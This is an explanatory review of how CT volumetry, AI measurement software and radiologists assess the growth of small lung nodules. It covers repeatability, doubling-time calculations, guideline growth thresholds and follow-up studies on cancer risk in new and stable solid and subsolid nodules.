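| 12 mm | −12% (15) | 0% (8) | +7% (17) | +21% (16) |

Deep learning clearly helped with ground-glass nodules, but the conventional program was better on 5 mm solid nodules. InferRead also underestimated many of the 12 mm nodules. Peters and colleagues think this is because its developers calibrated it mainly on nodules under 6 mm. All the artificial nodules touched vessels, which made the smallest ones especially hard to outline.

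### The repeatability coefficient

The usual measure of consistency is the repeatability coefficient (RC), the difference that 95% of repeated measurements of an unchanged nodule stay within. The formula is:

RC = 1.96 × √2 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement. The formula includes √2 because both measurements contain error, and 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The coefficient is therefore about 2.8 times σ.

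Prokop and colleagues give the values behind the ESTI recommendation. The last column of the table shows how far a single measurement of a 5.8 mm nodule (100 mm³) may be from the true diameter, with 95% confidence.

| Method | Repeatability coefficient | Error in one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| One diameter, measured by hand | 1.5 mm | ±1.1 mm |
| Average of three diameters, measured by hand | About 0.9 mm | ±0.6 mm |
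| Older volumetry software | 20–25% of volume | About ±0.3 mm |
| Current software, nodule well outlined | 15% of volume (assumed) | ±0.2 mm |

The second row is probably too optimistic. Averaging three measurements reduces the error that much only if the three errors are independent, but a reader who places the edge of a blurry nodule too far out in one direction will probably do the same in the others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement Variability of Persistent Pulmonary Subsolid Nodules on Same-Day Repeat CT*, found no gain from averaging two diameters. When the same radiologist measured both scans, the longest diameter varied by ±1.3 mm, and so did the average of the longest and shortest. The nodules in that study were subsolid, so averaging may help more with solid nodules, which have sharper edges.

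The 15% in the last row is an assumption that Prokop and colleagues base on repeat scans of metastases, tumours that have spread to the lungs from elsewhere. Metastases tend to be rounder and smoother than the nodules found at screening, so software should outline them more easily. Many of those scanned were also much larger than 100 mm³. Most of the error arises at the surface, and a small nodule has more surface relative to its volume.

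### Repeat scans of nodules under 100 mm³

Bartlett, Kemp and colleagues (2021), in *Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry*, scanned patients at the Royal Brompton Hospital in London twice, 2 to 13 minutes apart, and compared the volumes of 100 solid nodules in 41 people. None of the patients had a known cancer elsewhere. The nodules averaged 81 mm³, and 65 of them had irregular edges.

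The researchers expected more variation than in the metastasis studies but found less. For 95% of nodules, the difference between the two volumes should lie between −16.4% and +14.6%. For the 58 nodules of 30 to 80 mm³ (about 3.9 to 5.3 mm wide), the limits were −16.8% and +16.2%, only slightly wider than for the larger ones. The largest difference among the 100 nodules was 33%.

These results support ESTI's 15% figure for nodules well under 100 mm³, but they were obtained under favourable conditions. Bartlett and colleagues used one scanner, one measuring program and identical settings for both scans, and only two of the 100 nodules touched the lung's lining.

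Ordinary follow-up scans are months apart, and the patient may breathe differently each time. *Reproducibility of Volumetric Computed Tomography of Stable Small Pulmonary Nodules* (Smith, Rahman and colleagues, 2015) measured 89 stable nodules of 3 to 13 mm, each on three or more routine scans at an American veterans' hospital. The standard deviation of the repeated measurements was 5.7% of a nodule's volume, whatever its size. By the formula above, this gives a repeatability coefficient of about 16%, almost the same as in London.

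That agreement is partly built in, because Smith and colleagues counted a nodule as stable only if its volume had changed by no more than 25%. They therefore repeated the analysis on 49 densely calcified nodules, old scars that rarely change, and found a standard deviation of 5.2%, which makes the main result more convincing. The 15% does not apply to the nodules they excluded, about 30% of the total, because the software could not outline them properly. Most of these touched the chest wall, a vessel or a fissure.

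### From two volumes to a doubling time

A 25% rise in volume is more worrying after three months than after a year. Doctors therefore convert the change into a volume doubling time, which assumes that the nodule grows exponentially:

Doubling time = interval × log 2 / log (later volume / earlier volume)

Suppose software measures a 5 mm nodule at 65 mm³ on the first scan and 82 mm³ on the second, a rise of 25%. Its diameter has increased only from 5 mm to 5.4 mm. Log 2 divided by log 1.25 is about 3.1, so the volume doubling time is 3.1 times the interval between scans. If the scans were three months apart, the doubling time is about 283 days, close to the median of 248 days that Prokop and colleagues cite for solid cancers. If they were a year apart, it is about 1,130 days, which means the nodule is growing very slowly.

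If the nodule has not grown, the whole 25% is measurement error. The same error looks like a cancer after three months but like almost nothing after a year. An error of 15% gives an apparent doubling time of about 450 days at three months and 1,810 days at a year.

The same problem can hide real growth. A nodule that doubles every 400 days grows by 17% in three months. With a repeatability coefficient of 15%, the measured change could range from almost zero to about 35%, so the calculated doubling time could be as short as 210 days, or the nodule could appear not to grow at all. After a year, the same nodule has grown by 88%, and the calculated doubling time should fall between about 320 and 530 days. Prokop and colleagues note that for slower-growing nodules, a short interval may not even show whether the nodule is growing or shrinking. Fitting a growth curve to measurements from three or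 more scans reduces the error.

Smith and colleagues found that stable nodules could appear to grow quickly when the scans were close together. In nine of the 579 pairs of scans they compared, an unchanged nodule appeared to be growing fast enough to double in less than 400 days. All nine pairs were taken no more than 100 days apart. Six of the nodules were under 6 mm, and none was over 8 mm.

A new nodule has no earlier measured volume, so its doubling time depends on a guess about its size at the previous scan. Suppose a 30 mm³ nodule appears three months after a clear scan. If it was just under 2 mm wide at the earlier scan, its volume must have doubled at least every 31 days. If scans can miss nodules up to 3 mm wide, the longest possible doubling time is 91 days. Prokop and colleagues point out that growth fast enough to produce a large new nodule within a few months suggests infection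 or inflammation more than cancer.

### Definitions of growth

Guidelines differ widely in how much a nodule must change to count as growing. The table applies their rules to a solid nodule that was 5 mm wide on the first scan.

| Rule | Definition of growth | Rise in volume needed | Diameter reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | Volume up by at least 25% | 25% | 5.4 mm |
| ESTI, 3 months | Doubling time under 250 days | 29% | 5.4 mm |
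| ESTI, 6 months | Doubling time under 400 days | 37% | 5.6 mm |
| ESTI, 12 months | Doubling time under 500 days | 66% | 5.9 mm |
| Lung-RADS 2022 | Mean diameter up by more than 1.5 mm within a year | 120% | 6.5 mm |
| Fleischner Society | Diameter up by 2 mm | 174% | 7.0 mm |

ESTI's limits change with the interval between scans because of measurement error. Prokop and colleagues would ideally investigate every nodule that doubles in less than 600 days, a fixed limit they attribute to the European position statement of 2017. But a nodule at that limit grows by only 11% in three months, which is less than the repeatability coefficient. If the coefficient is 15%, about 7% of unchanged nodules would appear to be growing faster than the limit. With a limit of 250 days, a nodule has to grow by 29% in three months, which error alone would almost never produce.

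This limit lets some cancers pass the first check. A cancer that doubles every 300 days grows by about 23% in three months and would usually stay under the limit. ESTI accepts this because the person has another scan six months later, when growth is easier to measure. As a further safeguard, specialists from several fields discuss any nodule that has widened by 5 mm since the first scan, however slowly it grew.

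The British rule counts a nodule as growing if its volume has increased by at least 25%, whatever the interval between scans. Doctors also calculate the doubling time and investigate if it is under 400 days. Any nodule that has grown by 25% in three months meets this condition too. Over one year, a nodule has to grow by 88% to meet it, so one that has grown by 30% counts as growing but not as fast-growing.

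Bartlett and colleagues suggest lowering the British threshold to 15% for small nodules when both scans use identical settings. They calculate that this would not change the care of nodules of 30 to 80 mm³, which would still be small at the 12-month scan. For nodules of 115 to 150 mm³, it could avoid a delay of up to six months. About one in 40 unchanged nodules would exceed the lower threshold by chance, but they consider this acceptable because such a nodule would have at least one more scan before any biopsy.

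A rule based on a fixed increase in diameter requires small nodules to grow proportionally more than large ones. To widen by 1.5 mm in a year, the Lung-RADS threshold, a 5 mm nodule must double in volume about every 320 days. A 10 mm nodule has to increase in volume by only 52%, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 600 days. A 5 mm nodule that reached 6 mm in a year would have increased in volume by 73%, which counts as growth under ESTI's volume rule but not under Lung-RADS.

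The 1.5 mm limit is also no larger than the repeatability coefficient for a single diameter measured by hand. Prokop and colleagues expect a diameter rule to send more benign nodules for investigation and leave more growing ones in follow-up than a volume rule would. ESTI uses 1.5 mm only when software cannot outline the nodule, and also requires the growth to be visible on the images.

### Changes between scans

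All these calculations assume that both scans and both measurements were done in the same way. But a hospital may update its software or buy a different program between a patient's scans. When Peters and colleagues compared InferRead with the Siemens program on solid 5 mm nodules, InferRead's volume could be anything from 36% lower to 57% higher. If a hospital switched from the Siemens program to InferRead, an unchanged nodule could appear to grow by as much as 57%. Over three months, that would give a doubling time of 141 days.

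The solution is to measure the old scan again with the new software, as ESTI recommends. If software can outline a nodule on only one of the two scans, the radiologist has to measure both by hand, because an effective diameter from software is usually slightly smaller than an average diameter measured by hand.

The reconstruction kernel can change even the type of nodule that software reports. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, ran Coreline's AVIEW-LCS on scans of 300 people from a Chinese screening study and looked at the nodule that would determine each person's next step in care. The software detected this nodule about as often with a sharp kernel (82%) as with a medium-soft one (87%). But among the detected nodules that it also ranked as the largest, it agreed with radiologists on the type in only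 11 of 62 cases with the sharp kernel, compared with 50 of 57 with the medium-soft one.

In one example, the software labelled a solid nodule as calcified when it used the sharp kernel. Doctors generally treat calcified nodules as benign, so this mistake could end follow-up before anyone measured growth. The programs in *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* also mistook solid nodules for calcified ones.

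Mao and colleagues found little difference between 1 mm and 2 mm slices, but they tested only detection and nodule type. For volume, Bartlett and colleagues name slice thickness and the reconstruction method as the main sources of variation between scans. If either has changed, they advise keeping the 25% threshold. Radiation dose seems to matter less. Peters and colleagues changed the X-ray tube's voltage, which affects the dose, and found no significant effect on the measured volumes of solid nodules.

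Breathing also affects the measured size of a nodule. When the lungs hold less air, the tissue around the nodule is denser and its edge is harder to find. Comparisons of scans taken after breathing in and after breathing out have found differences in nodule volume of up to about 23%, although most found less. The heartbeat can also shift or blur a nodule. Technicians can reduce these effects by asking for a full breath in at every scan, but the amount of air in the lungs will still vary between scans.

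### Subsolid nodules

Kim and colleagues published repeat-scan data on subsolid nodules, with diameters measured by hand, ten years before Prokop and colleagues wrote that they knew of none. Kim and colleagues used pairs of scans from 69 patients in Seoul, taken within ten minutes of each other, and did not tell the radiologists how much time separated them. The radiologists could see the first scan and its measurements while they measured the second, as they would in everyday work.

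| Measurement | Same radiologist for both scans | Different radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Whole nodule, longest diameter | ±1.3 mm | ±2.2 mm |
| Solid part, lung display setting | ±1.2 mm | ±3.7 mm |
| Solid part, soft-tissue display setting | ±0.8 mm | ±1.5 mm |

The solid part matters most for judging invasion but is the hardest to measure consistently. With the lung setting, it was only about 5 to 6 mm wide on average, so an uncertainty of 3.7 mm makes the measurement almost useless for judging growth when different radiologists measure the scans. The soft-tissue setting gave smaller differences in millimetres, partly because it shows less of the solid part, but the relative uncertainty was still 47%.

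Four radiologists also judged whether each nodule had changed. The three trainees among them reported growth or shrinkage in 30 of their 207 readings, although no nodule could have changed in ten minutes. The fourth radiologist, who had 25 years' experience, made no such mistake. The test included only one senior radiologist, so experience may not fully explain the difference.

### AI's consistency compared with radiologists'

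Software is more consistent than radiologists measuring by hand, at least for solid nodules that it can outline. Snoeckx and colleagues report that manual diameters vary by ±1.4 mm when one radiologist measures a nodule twice and by ±1.7 mm between two radiologists. In the London study, a second radiologist using the software on the same scan got exactly the same volume for 95 of the 100 nodules, so the remaining variation must come mainly from differences between the scans.

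The two London radiologists did not correct the software's outlines. In *Interobserver Variability in Manual Versus Semi-Automatic CT Assessments of Small Lung Nodule* (Zacharias and Svahn, 2024), three Swedish radiologists could correct them. They measured 26 solid nodules of about 3 to 10 mm, both by hand and with software. After rounding to whole millimetres, their diameters differed for 17 nodules by hand and for nine with software. But several of the software volumes still differed by more than 25% between radiologists, enough to count as growth under the British rule.

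The corrections probably explain much of this. One radiologist changed the software's outline for 24 of the 26 nodules, another for 19 and the third for 10. Correcting a bad outline makes a measurement more accurate, but measurements lose some of the software's consistency if radiologists disagree about which outlines are bad. A radiologist comparing two scans should therefore check both outlines together and apply the same standard to each.

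Software can also make decisions about subsolid nodules more consistent. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, radiologists chose follow-up plans under an American cancer guideline, with and without software. They disagreed on 39% of patients without it and 26% with it. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.44 to 0.62. Greater agreement does not show that the plans were better, because radiologists using the same program can all repeat its mistakes.

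Pathologists can measure a tumour directly after surgeons remove it. *Accuracy and reproducibility of tumor size measurement using a deep-learning–based CDSS* compared sizes from a commercial AI program and the original radiology reports with pathologists' measurements of 176 lung cancers. Agreement was good (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the program missed 14 of the tumours. These results do not establish how well the program measures a 5 mm nodule, because they come only from cancers that surgeons chose to remove.

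The evidence is weakest for fully automatic AI. In both the London and the American study, a doctor marked each nodule before the software outlined it, so neither tested a program that finds and measures nodules by itself. The phantom results suggest that such programs differ widely. InferRead's volumes for identical solid 5 mm nodules had a standard deviation of 21%, almost four times the 5.7% that Smith and colleagues found in patients. The comparison is somewhat unfair to InferRead because the artificial nodules touched different vessels in different parts of the lung, and some of that error would cancel out if the program measured the same nodule twice.

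## Follow-up studies: small nodules and nodules that do not grow

Even when software measures a nodule exactly, the measurement helps a doctor only if researchers know how often nodules of that size or growth rate turn out to be cancer. They find out by following large groups of people for years and counting the cancers.

### Cancer risk by size

NELSON provides the most detailed figures. Horeweg, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2014), in *Lung cancer probability in patients with CT-detected pulmonary nodules*, analysed 9,681 nodules among 7,155 people screened. They used the national cancer registry to identify who had lung cancer within two years of a scan.

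| Finding on the scan | Lung cancer within two years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No nodule | 0.4% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Diameter under 5 mm | 0.4% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Diameter 5 to 10 mm | 1.3% | 1.0–1.8% |
| Diameter 10 mm or more | 15.2% | 12.7–18.1% |
| Volume up to 100 mm³ | 0.6% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Volume 100 to 300 mm³ | 2.4% | 1.7–3.5% |
| Volume 300 mm³ or more | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% |

About 1 in 250 of the heavy smokers studied developed lung cancer within two years, whether they had nodules under 5 mm or no nodules at all. A 4 mm nodule on a first scan is therefore no reason to bring someone back before the next routine scan.

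The result for nodules up to 100 mm³ is slightly less reassuring. The difference between 0.6% and 0.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). If it is real, these nodules would account for about two extra cancers per 1,000 people. The group includes nodules up to 5.8 mm wide, so a slightly higher risk would not be surprising.

The numbers from the American trial are similar, although its radiologists measured by hand. Prokop and colleagues cite 12 cancers among 3,822 nodules of 4 to 6 mm on first scans (0.3%), and 46 among 1,959 nodules of 7 to 10 mm (2.3%). Small nodules are so common that the 4 to 6 mm group contained about a fifth of these 58 cancers. When guidelines leave such nodules until the next annual scan, a few of them will be cancers that the scan has to find in time.

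An annual scan should usually find a cancer in a small nodule before it reaches 2 cm, the size at which spread to the lymph nodes becomes a greater concern. Prokop and colleagues calculate that a cancer just under 100 mm³ would have to double in volume at least every 68 days to reach that size within a year, and they expect fewer than 5% of cancers to grow that fast between scans. If 0.3% of small nodules are cancer, fewer than 2 in every 10,000 small nodules would reach 2 cm before the annual scan.

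### New nodules

A 5 mm nodule on a first scan may be a scar from an infection 30 years ago. If a 5 mm nodule appears on a later scan where the previous year's scan showed nothing, an old scar is no longer plausible. The nodule must have grown from something too small to see within a year, so the main remaining explanations are infection, inflammation and cancer.

The time since the last clear scan helps distinguish between them. Prokop and colleagues calculated the slowest doubling time that would produce a new nodule of each size shown in the table. The lower number in each pair applies if the earlier scan could have missed a nodule up to 2 mm wide, and the higher number applies if it could have missed one up to 3 mm wide.

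| Size of new nodule | 3 months after a clear scan | 6 months after | 12 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm³ (3.9 mm) | 31–91 days | 63–183 days | 126–365 days |
| 100 mm³ (5.8 mm) | 20–33 days | 39–67 days | 79–133 days |
| 250 mm³ (7.8 mm) | 15–22 days | 31–45 days | 61–90 days |
| 500 mm³ (9.8 mm) | 13–18 days | 26–36 days | 52–72 days |

The fastest-growing cancer in the Korean study that Prokop and colleagues use for comparison doubled every 31 days. A 500 mm³ nodule that appears within three months has grown faster than that and is almost certainly an infection or inflammation. A 30 mm³ nodule that appears after a year could be cancer, infection or inflammation, since many cancers grow at that speed.

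The 30 mm³ threshold comes from NELSON. The ASCO Post reports that 5% to 7% of participants had a new solid nodule at each screening round, and that a cut-off of 27 mm³ had more than 95% sensitivity for cancer. ESTI rounds the cut-off to 30 mm³ and recommends another scan after three months for new solid nodules of at least that size.

That scan is useful mainly because so many new nodules disappear. Walter, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Persisting new nodules in incidence rounds of the NELSON CT lung cancer screening study*, followed 1,020 new solid nodules in 680 participants, leaving out the large ones that went straight to a specialist. By the next scan, 55% had gone. The comparison with nodules found on first scans is clearest for those of 50 to 500 mm³:

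| Solid nodules of 50 to 500 mm³ | Still there at the next scan | Cancer among those still there | Cancer among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found on the first scan | 90% | 3% | 2.8% |
| New at a later scan | 44% | 10% | About 4% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and their underlying counts. When a radiologist first sees a new nodule, it is only moderately more likely to be cancer than an old one of the same size. If it is still there at the next scan, the risk is about three times as high. A short wait therefore spares many people a biopsy for an infection that was already clearing up.

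Radiologists should also look again at the earlier scan when a nodule seems new. Walter and colleagues found that 22% of these nodules disappeared if a faint speck was visible on the earlier scan, compared with 65% if nothing was visible. According to Prokop and colleagues, 22% of nodules that were at least 30 mm³ and visible in hindsight were cancer. ESTI advises immediate investigation if such a nodule has obviously grown.

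*Incidence rate and malignancy risk in new nodules in a lung cancer screening programme* (Creamer, Horst and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent data from SUMMIT, a London screening study that used detection software alongside radiologists. At the first annual scan, 670 of 6,033 people (11.1%) had new nodules, and 20 of the 670 (3.0%) had cancer. The next table leaves out subsolid nodules and typical lymph nodes, none of which proved to be cancer.

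| Largest new nodule at the annual scan | Cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 mm³ | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |
| 30 to 80 mm³ | 2 of 99 | 2.0% |
| 80 to 200 mm³ | 2 of 81 | 2.5% |
| Over 200 mm³ | 14 of 127 | 11.0% |

A new nodule of 30 to 80 mm³ is roughly 4 to 5 mm wide. Its 2.0% cancer risk is more than six times the 0.3% that the American trial recorded for nodules of 4 to 6 mm on first scans. The 2.0% estimate is based on only two cancers, so the true risk could be anywhere from 0.3% to 7%, but the difference is in the same direction as in NELSON.

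The SUMMIT figures give less support to 30 mm³ as the exact cutoff. Risk barely changed between the three smallest groups, and two cancers were below the cutoff. Across all the scans in the study, raising the cutoff from 30 to 80 mm³ would have spared 131 people without cancer an early repeat scan, but delayed diagnosis for two people with cancer. The study did not measure how much harm a delay of several months would do, so it does not show whether the higher cutoff would be better overall.

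Nodules that first appeared on an early repeat scan, usually after about three months, were much less likely to be cancer. Only one of 160 people with such a nodule had cancer, which would fit with most of these nodules having grown too fast to be tumours. ESTI applies the 30 mm³ limit to these nodules as well, which may lead to repeated three-month scans with very little benefit. However, the confidence interval for the risk extends to 3.4%, so this study alone does not justify abandoning the rule.

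### The two-year rule

For decades, doctors regarded a nodule that had not grown in two years as benign. Slattery, Foley and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term follow-up of non-calcified pulmonary nodules (<10 mm)*, trace this rule to a 1958 article by Good and Wilson. That article built on three that Good had co-written in 1953, when doctors followed nodules on chest X-rays.

In *Does 2-year stability imply that pulmonary nodules are benign?*, Yankelevitz and Henschke (1997) reviewed the original articles behind the rule that a nodule is benign if it has not grown for two years, and found no data to support it. One of those articles, from 1953, described 156 nodules and masses, 1 to 14 cm wide, that surgeons had removed. Earlier X-rays existed for 74 of them. Of those 74, 26 had not grown, and 9 of the 26 were cancer.

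Yankelevitz and Henschke calculated that the absence of growth had a predictive value of 65% for a benign nodule, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 72%. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Had not grown | Had grown or newly appeared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| Cancer | 9 | 23 | 32 |

In this series, 40% of the benign nodules and 28% of the cancers had not grown, so a stable X-ray made cancer only a little less likely.

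But the 65% is a poor guide to nodules found today. It comes from only 26 cases, and MDedge gives a confidence interval of 47% to 83%. More importantly, surgeons had removed every nodule in the series, so it probably left out nodules that looked harmless and stayed the same for two years. The nodules and masses were also at least 1 cm wide, and growths of that size are much more likely to be cancer than a 5 mm nodule. Yankelevitz and Henschke showed that the two-year rule lacked proper evidence, but they did not show that it was wrong.

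### What stability rules out

A nodule that looks unchanged may have stopped growing, or it may be growing too slowly to detect. The slowest growth that can be detected depends on the measurement method and the time between scans. The table shows the growth that a "stable" result rules out under different definitions of growth, ignoring measurement error.

| Result | Rules out a doubling time shorter than |
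|---|---|
| Volume up by less than 25% after 12 months (British) | 1,130 days |
| 6 mm nodule, diameter up by less than 2 mm after 24 months (Fleischner) | 590 days |
| 6 mm nodule, diameter up by no more than 1.5 mm after 6 months (Lung-RADS) | 190 days |
| 8 mm nodule, diameter up by no more than 1.5 mm after 3 months (Lung-RADS) | 120 days |

Measuring volume for one year rules out much slower growth than measuring diameter for two years. The two Lung-RADS results rule out only fast growth. A 6 mm cancer that doubled in volume every 248 days, the median for solid cancers in the Korean study, would be about 7.1 mm wide after six months, so it would count as stable.

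Some cancers grow far more slowly. The slowest solid cancer in the Korean study had a doubling time of 2,122 days, almost six years. At that rate, a 6 mm nodule gains 13% in volume in one year, which is within the usual measurement error and too little to meet any guideline's definition of growth. After two years, it is only 6.5 mm wide.

It is less clear how common such slow solid cancers are. Prokop and colleagues report doubling times of more than 600 days for a substantial number of tumours of two common adenocarcinoma types. But in I-ELCAP, an international screening programme, all 99 cancers that appeared as solid nodules doubled in less than 400 days. Very slow solid cancers exist, but their share probably depends on how doctors found the cancers and which patients had repeated scans before treatment.

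Subsolid cancers usually grow slowly. The Korean researchers found a median doubling time of 665 days for part-solid nodules and 648 days for pure ground-glass nodules. They measured the whole nodule, so the solid core of a part-solid nodule may have grown at a different rate. A 6 mm nodule that doubles in volume every 650 days is still under 8 mm after two years, which is why the two-year rule was never suitable for subsolid nodules.

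### Solid nodules that stayed the same

The best evidence on stable nodules again comes from NELSON, because its researchers followed benign and malignant nodules together. Horeweg and colleagues found the following two-year risks:

| Volume doubling time | Lung cancer within two years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 days or less | 9.9% | 6.9–14.1% |
| 400 to 600 days | 4.0% | 1.8–8.3% |
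| 600 days or more | 0.8% | 0.4–1.7% |

In NELSON, nine out of ten people with fast-growing nodules were not diagnosed with cancer within two years. For people whose nodules grew slowly or not at all, the risk was 0.8%, compared with 0.4% for people without nodules, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). A stable nodule was therefore very probably benign, although two years is too short to identify every slow-growing cancer.

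Cancer was more common in a much smaller group in the Danish screening trial, where six of the 37 nodules (16%) that had shrunk or had a doubling time of more than a year were cancer. The researchers calculated doubling time from scans only three months apart, and over so short an interval measurement error can hide a good deal of growth. Their one-year cut-off also put some moderately fast-growing cancers in the slow group.

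Byrne and Hammer (2022), in *Malignant Nodules Detected on Lung Cancer Screening CT*, selected 76 people in one American hospital network who had a positive screening scan, at least one follow-up scan three months or more later, and then a lung cancer diagnosis. They remeasured each nodule to see when growth would first have been visible, defining growth in solid nodules as an increase of 1.5 mm in mean diameter or 25% in volume.

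| | By diameter | By volume |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that had grown by 3 months | 5% | 7% |
| Cancers that had grown by 6 months | 23% | 33% |
| Median time until growth was visible | 13 months | 11 months |

Solid cancers did little better than the group as a whole. By diameter, 7% had grown at three months and 30% at six.

These figures understate how well early repeat scans work. Thirty-eight people had started treatment before a three-month scan, and they probably had many of the fastest-growing and most suspicious tumours. The three-month figures are also too low because at least half the participants had their first follow-up scan at six months or later, so any growth by three months could not be recorded.

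Even so, a three-month scan provides limited reassurance. Suppose 2.4% of nodules are cancer, as among NELSON's nodules of 100 to 300 mm³, and benign nodules never grow. If 7% of the cancers have visibly grown at three months, finding no growth lowers the chance of cancer only from 2.4% to 2.2%. If 33% have grown at six months, it falls to 1.6%, and if half have grown at 11 months, it falls to 1.2%. The real reduction should be larger, since Byrne and Hammer's group was missing many fast-growing cancers.

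Nair and colleagues describe a patient with a nodule in the left upper lobe whose volume was stable at three months. At 12 months its average diameter had changed by only 1 mm, but its volume was growing fast enough to double in 350 days. The patient's heart and lung disease ruled out a biopsy or surgery, so doctors offered targeted radiotherapy without confirming that the nodule was cancer.

Few researchers have rescanned stable nodules many years later. Slattery and colleagues did so in Dublin, where they had screened 449 smokers and former smokers. Ninety-seven of them had nodules under 10 mm that did not change for two years. Seven years after the first scan, the researchers rescanned 83 of these people. The nodules were unchanged in 78 and smaller in four. In the other person, a solid nodule had grown from 6 to 9 mm but then stayed the same for another two years.

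None of the 83 had been diagnosed with cancer by that point, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The scans used 10 mm slices, so the measurements were crude, but this matters less over seven years than it would over one. A cancer that was 5 mm wide at the two-year scan and doubled in volume every 400 days would have been about 14 mm wide five years later, and hard to miss. But one that doubled every 2,122 days would have grown from 5 mm to less than 7 mm over the full seven years.

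Fourteen people did not have the seven-year scan. Nine had died of causes other than lung cancer, four declined, and one had already been diagnosed with lung cancer in a nodule that was stable for the first two years. A report of only the 83 scans would have omitted this cancer. The nodule was ground-glass, so the case does not contradict the result for solid nodules.

Once a surgeon removes a suspicious nodule, nobody can know how it would have grown. The 1953 series contained only removed nodules and so exaggerated the risk of the stable ones. A study of only the nodules that doctors were content to watch probably underestimates that risk. NELSON and SUMMIT both used cancer registries, which help when participants drop out but record only diagnosed cancers. In SUMMIT, half the participants with a new nodule at the annual scan had less than about 26 months of further follow-up. A 4 mm cancer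 that doubled in volume every 600 days would be about 5.4 mm wide by then, and would probably still count as benign.

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. Watch the Spot randomly assigned 24 American sites to more or less frequent scans and followed almost 35,000 people with nodules of up to 15 mm, most of them 5 to 7 mm. According to PCORI's *Pragmatic Trial of More versus Less Intensive Strategies*, the main outcome was the number of cancers that grew beyond 2 cm within two years.

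About 1.5% of the nodules were cancer. The pulmonologist Adam Fox described the trial's results, presented in 2025, in ReachMD's *Clinical Updates in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, an AstraZeneca-sponsored discussion among doctors. Less frequent scanning was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and Fox reported no difference in cancer stage or survival. This fits Byrne and Hammer's finding that early scans seldom reveal growth. The trial did not test whether doctors can safely stop scanning after one or two years, and the results for anxiety, biopsies and missed appointments were still to come.

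### Subsolid nodules over many years

Subsolid nodules disappear more often than solid ones, and they also grow more often. In *CT Scan Screening for Lung Cancer*, a study of a high-risk urban population, 26% of 442 subsolid nodules disappeared and 9.5% grew by at least 3 mm. Among 1,084 solid nodules, 10% disappeared and 3.4% grew. For this reason, guidelines first recommend a repeat scan to see whether a subsolid nodule is still there. If it is, a period without growth is much less reassuring than for a solid nodule.

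The Dublin cancer, for example, was a 3 mm ground-glass spot on the first scan. It looked like a small scar and did not change for two years. The woman missed her next annual scan. When she came to hospital with worsening emphysema, two years after the last stable scan, the spot was 15 mm wide and more solid, and surgeons removed the lobe. If the sizes are right, the nodule's volume had increased 125-fold, so it doubled at least every 105 days or so in those two years. It cannot have grown at the steady rate that calculations of doubling time assume.

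Researchers are uncertain how long a ground-glass nodule can stay stable before it grows, partly because most studies end too soon. In one early cohort of 120 subsolid nodules followed for a median of 4.2 years, 28% grew by at least 2 mm, all within three years. This is weak evidence that three years of follow-up is enough, because a study of that length can hardly detect growth that begins in the sixth year. A longer study described in the review *Pulmonary nodules* (2026) found that pure ground-glass nodules took a median of 71 months to enlarge. Of those that had been stable for ten years, 3.9% later grew.

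Growth does not always mean harm, though. In I-ELCAP, 2,392 of 57,496 first scans showed a pure ground-glass nodule, according to *The diagnosis and management of multiple ground-glass nodules in the lung*. Seventy-three of these nodules, about 3%, proved to be adenocarcinomas, and 19 of the 73 had developed a solid part. Radiology Today's *CT Allows Nonsurgical Management of Some Lung Nodules* reports that this change took a median of more than two years. The researchers, including Henschke and Yankelevitz, who had criticised the two-year rule for solid nodules, concluded that an annual scan is safe for a pure ground-glass nodule of any size.

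The largest question is whether to operate on a nodule that persists. *Subsolid pulmonary nodules*, a 2026 review of the guidelines by Patel and Bade, cites two recent studies from the journal *Chest* in favour of watching. Bader, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied the natural history of subsolid nodules, and the review cites their work as evidence that most of these nodules are low-grade adenocarcinomas with excellent long-term survival. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared immediate surgery with observation for nodules of up to 2 cm in which the solid part made up no more than a quarter of the width. After five years, 99% to 100% of patients in each group were alive and had had none of the events that the study counted as treatment failure.

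Surgery could hardly improve on that, and it removes working lung from people who often have emphysema. It also may not solve the problem, since 42% of the people with subsolid nodules in the urban screening study had more than one. If a surgeon removed only the largest, the others would still need to be watched.

The case for operating is that a cancer is easiest to cure before it becomes invasive. *The diagnosis and management of multiple ground-glass nodules in the lung* cites a study of early lung cancers in which everyone with a pure ground-glass tumour was free of recurrence five years after treatment, compared with 87.6% of people with part-solid tumours. Waiting until a solid part is large could therefore deprive some patients of a near-certain cure. But the comparison does not show that operating earlier would have helped the people with part-solid tumours, because some of those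 tumours may have been more aggressive from the start.

Li and colleagues' comparison also has limits. It was retrospective, so the reasons doctors and patients chose surgery or watching may also have affected the outcome. Five years is also short for nodules that can take six years to enlarge. For a small nodule that is almost entirely ground-glass, watching is still the better-supported choice, as long as it continues. The results do not apply to a nodule with a large or growing solid part, for which guidelines include biopsy or surgery as options.

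### When follow-up ends

Guidelines for nodules found by chance have to specify when scans can stop, while screening guidelines only have to specify when a person can return to annual scans, because the next annual scan will show the nodule anyway.

| Guideline | Solid nodule without significant growth | Stable subsolid nodule |
|---|---|---|
| British Thoracic Society 2015 | Ends after 1 year by volumetry, 2 years by diameter | Ends after 4 years |
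| Fleischner Society 2017 | Ends after 12 to 18 months if clearly stable, otherwise after 2 years | Ends after 5 years |
| Lung-RADS 2022 | Annual scans after 6 or 9 months | Annual scans continue |
| ESTI 2026 | Annual scans after 6 or 9 months | Annual scans continue |

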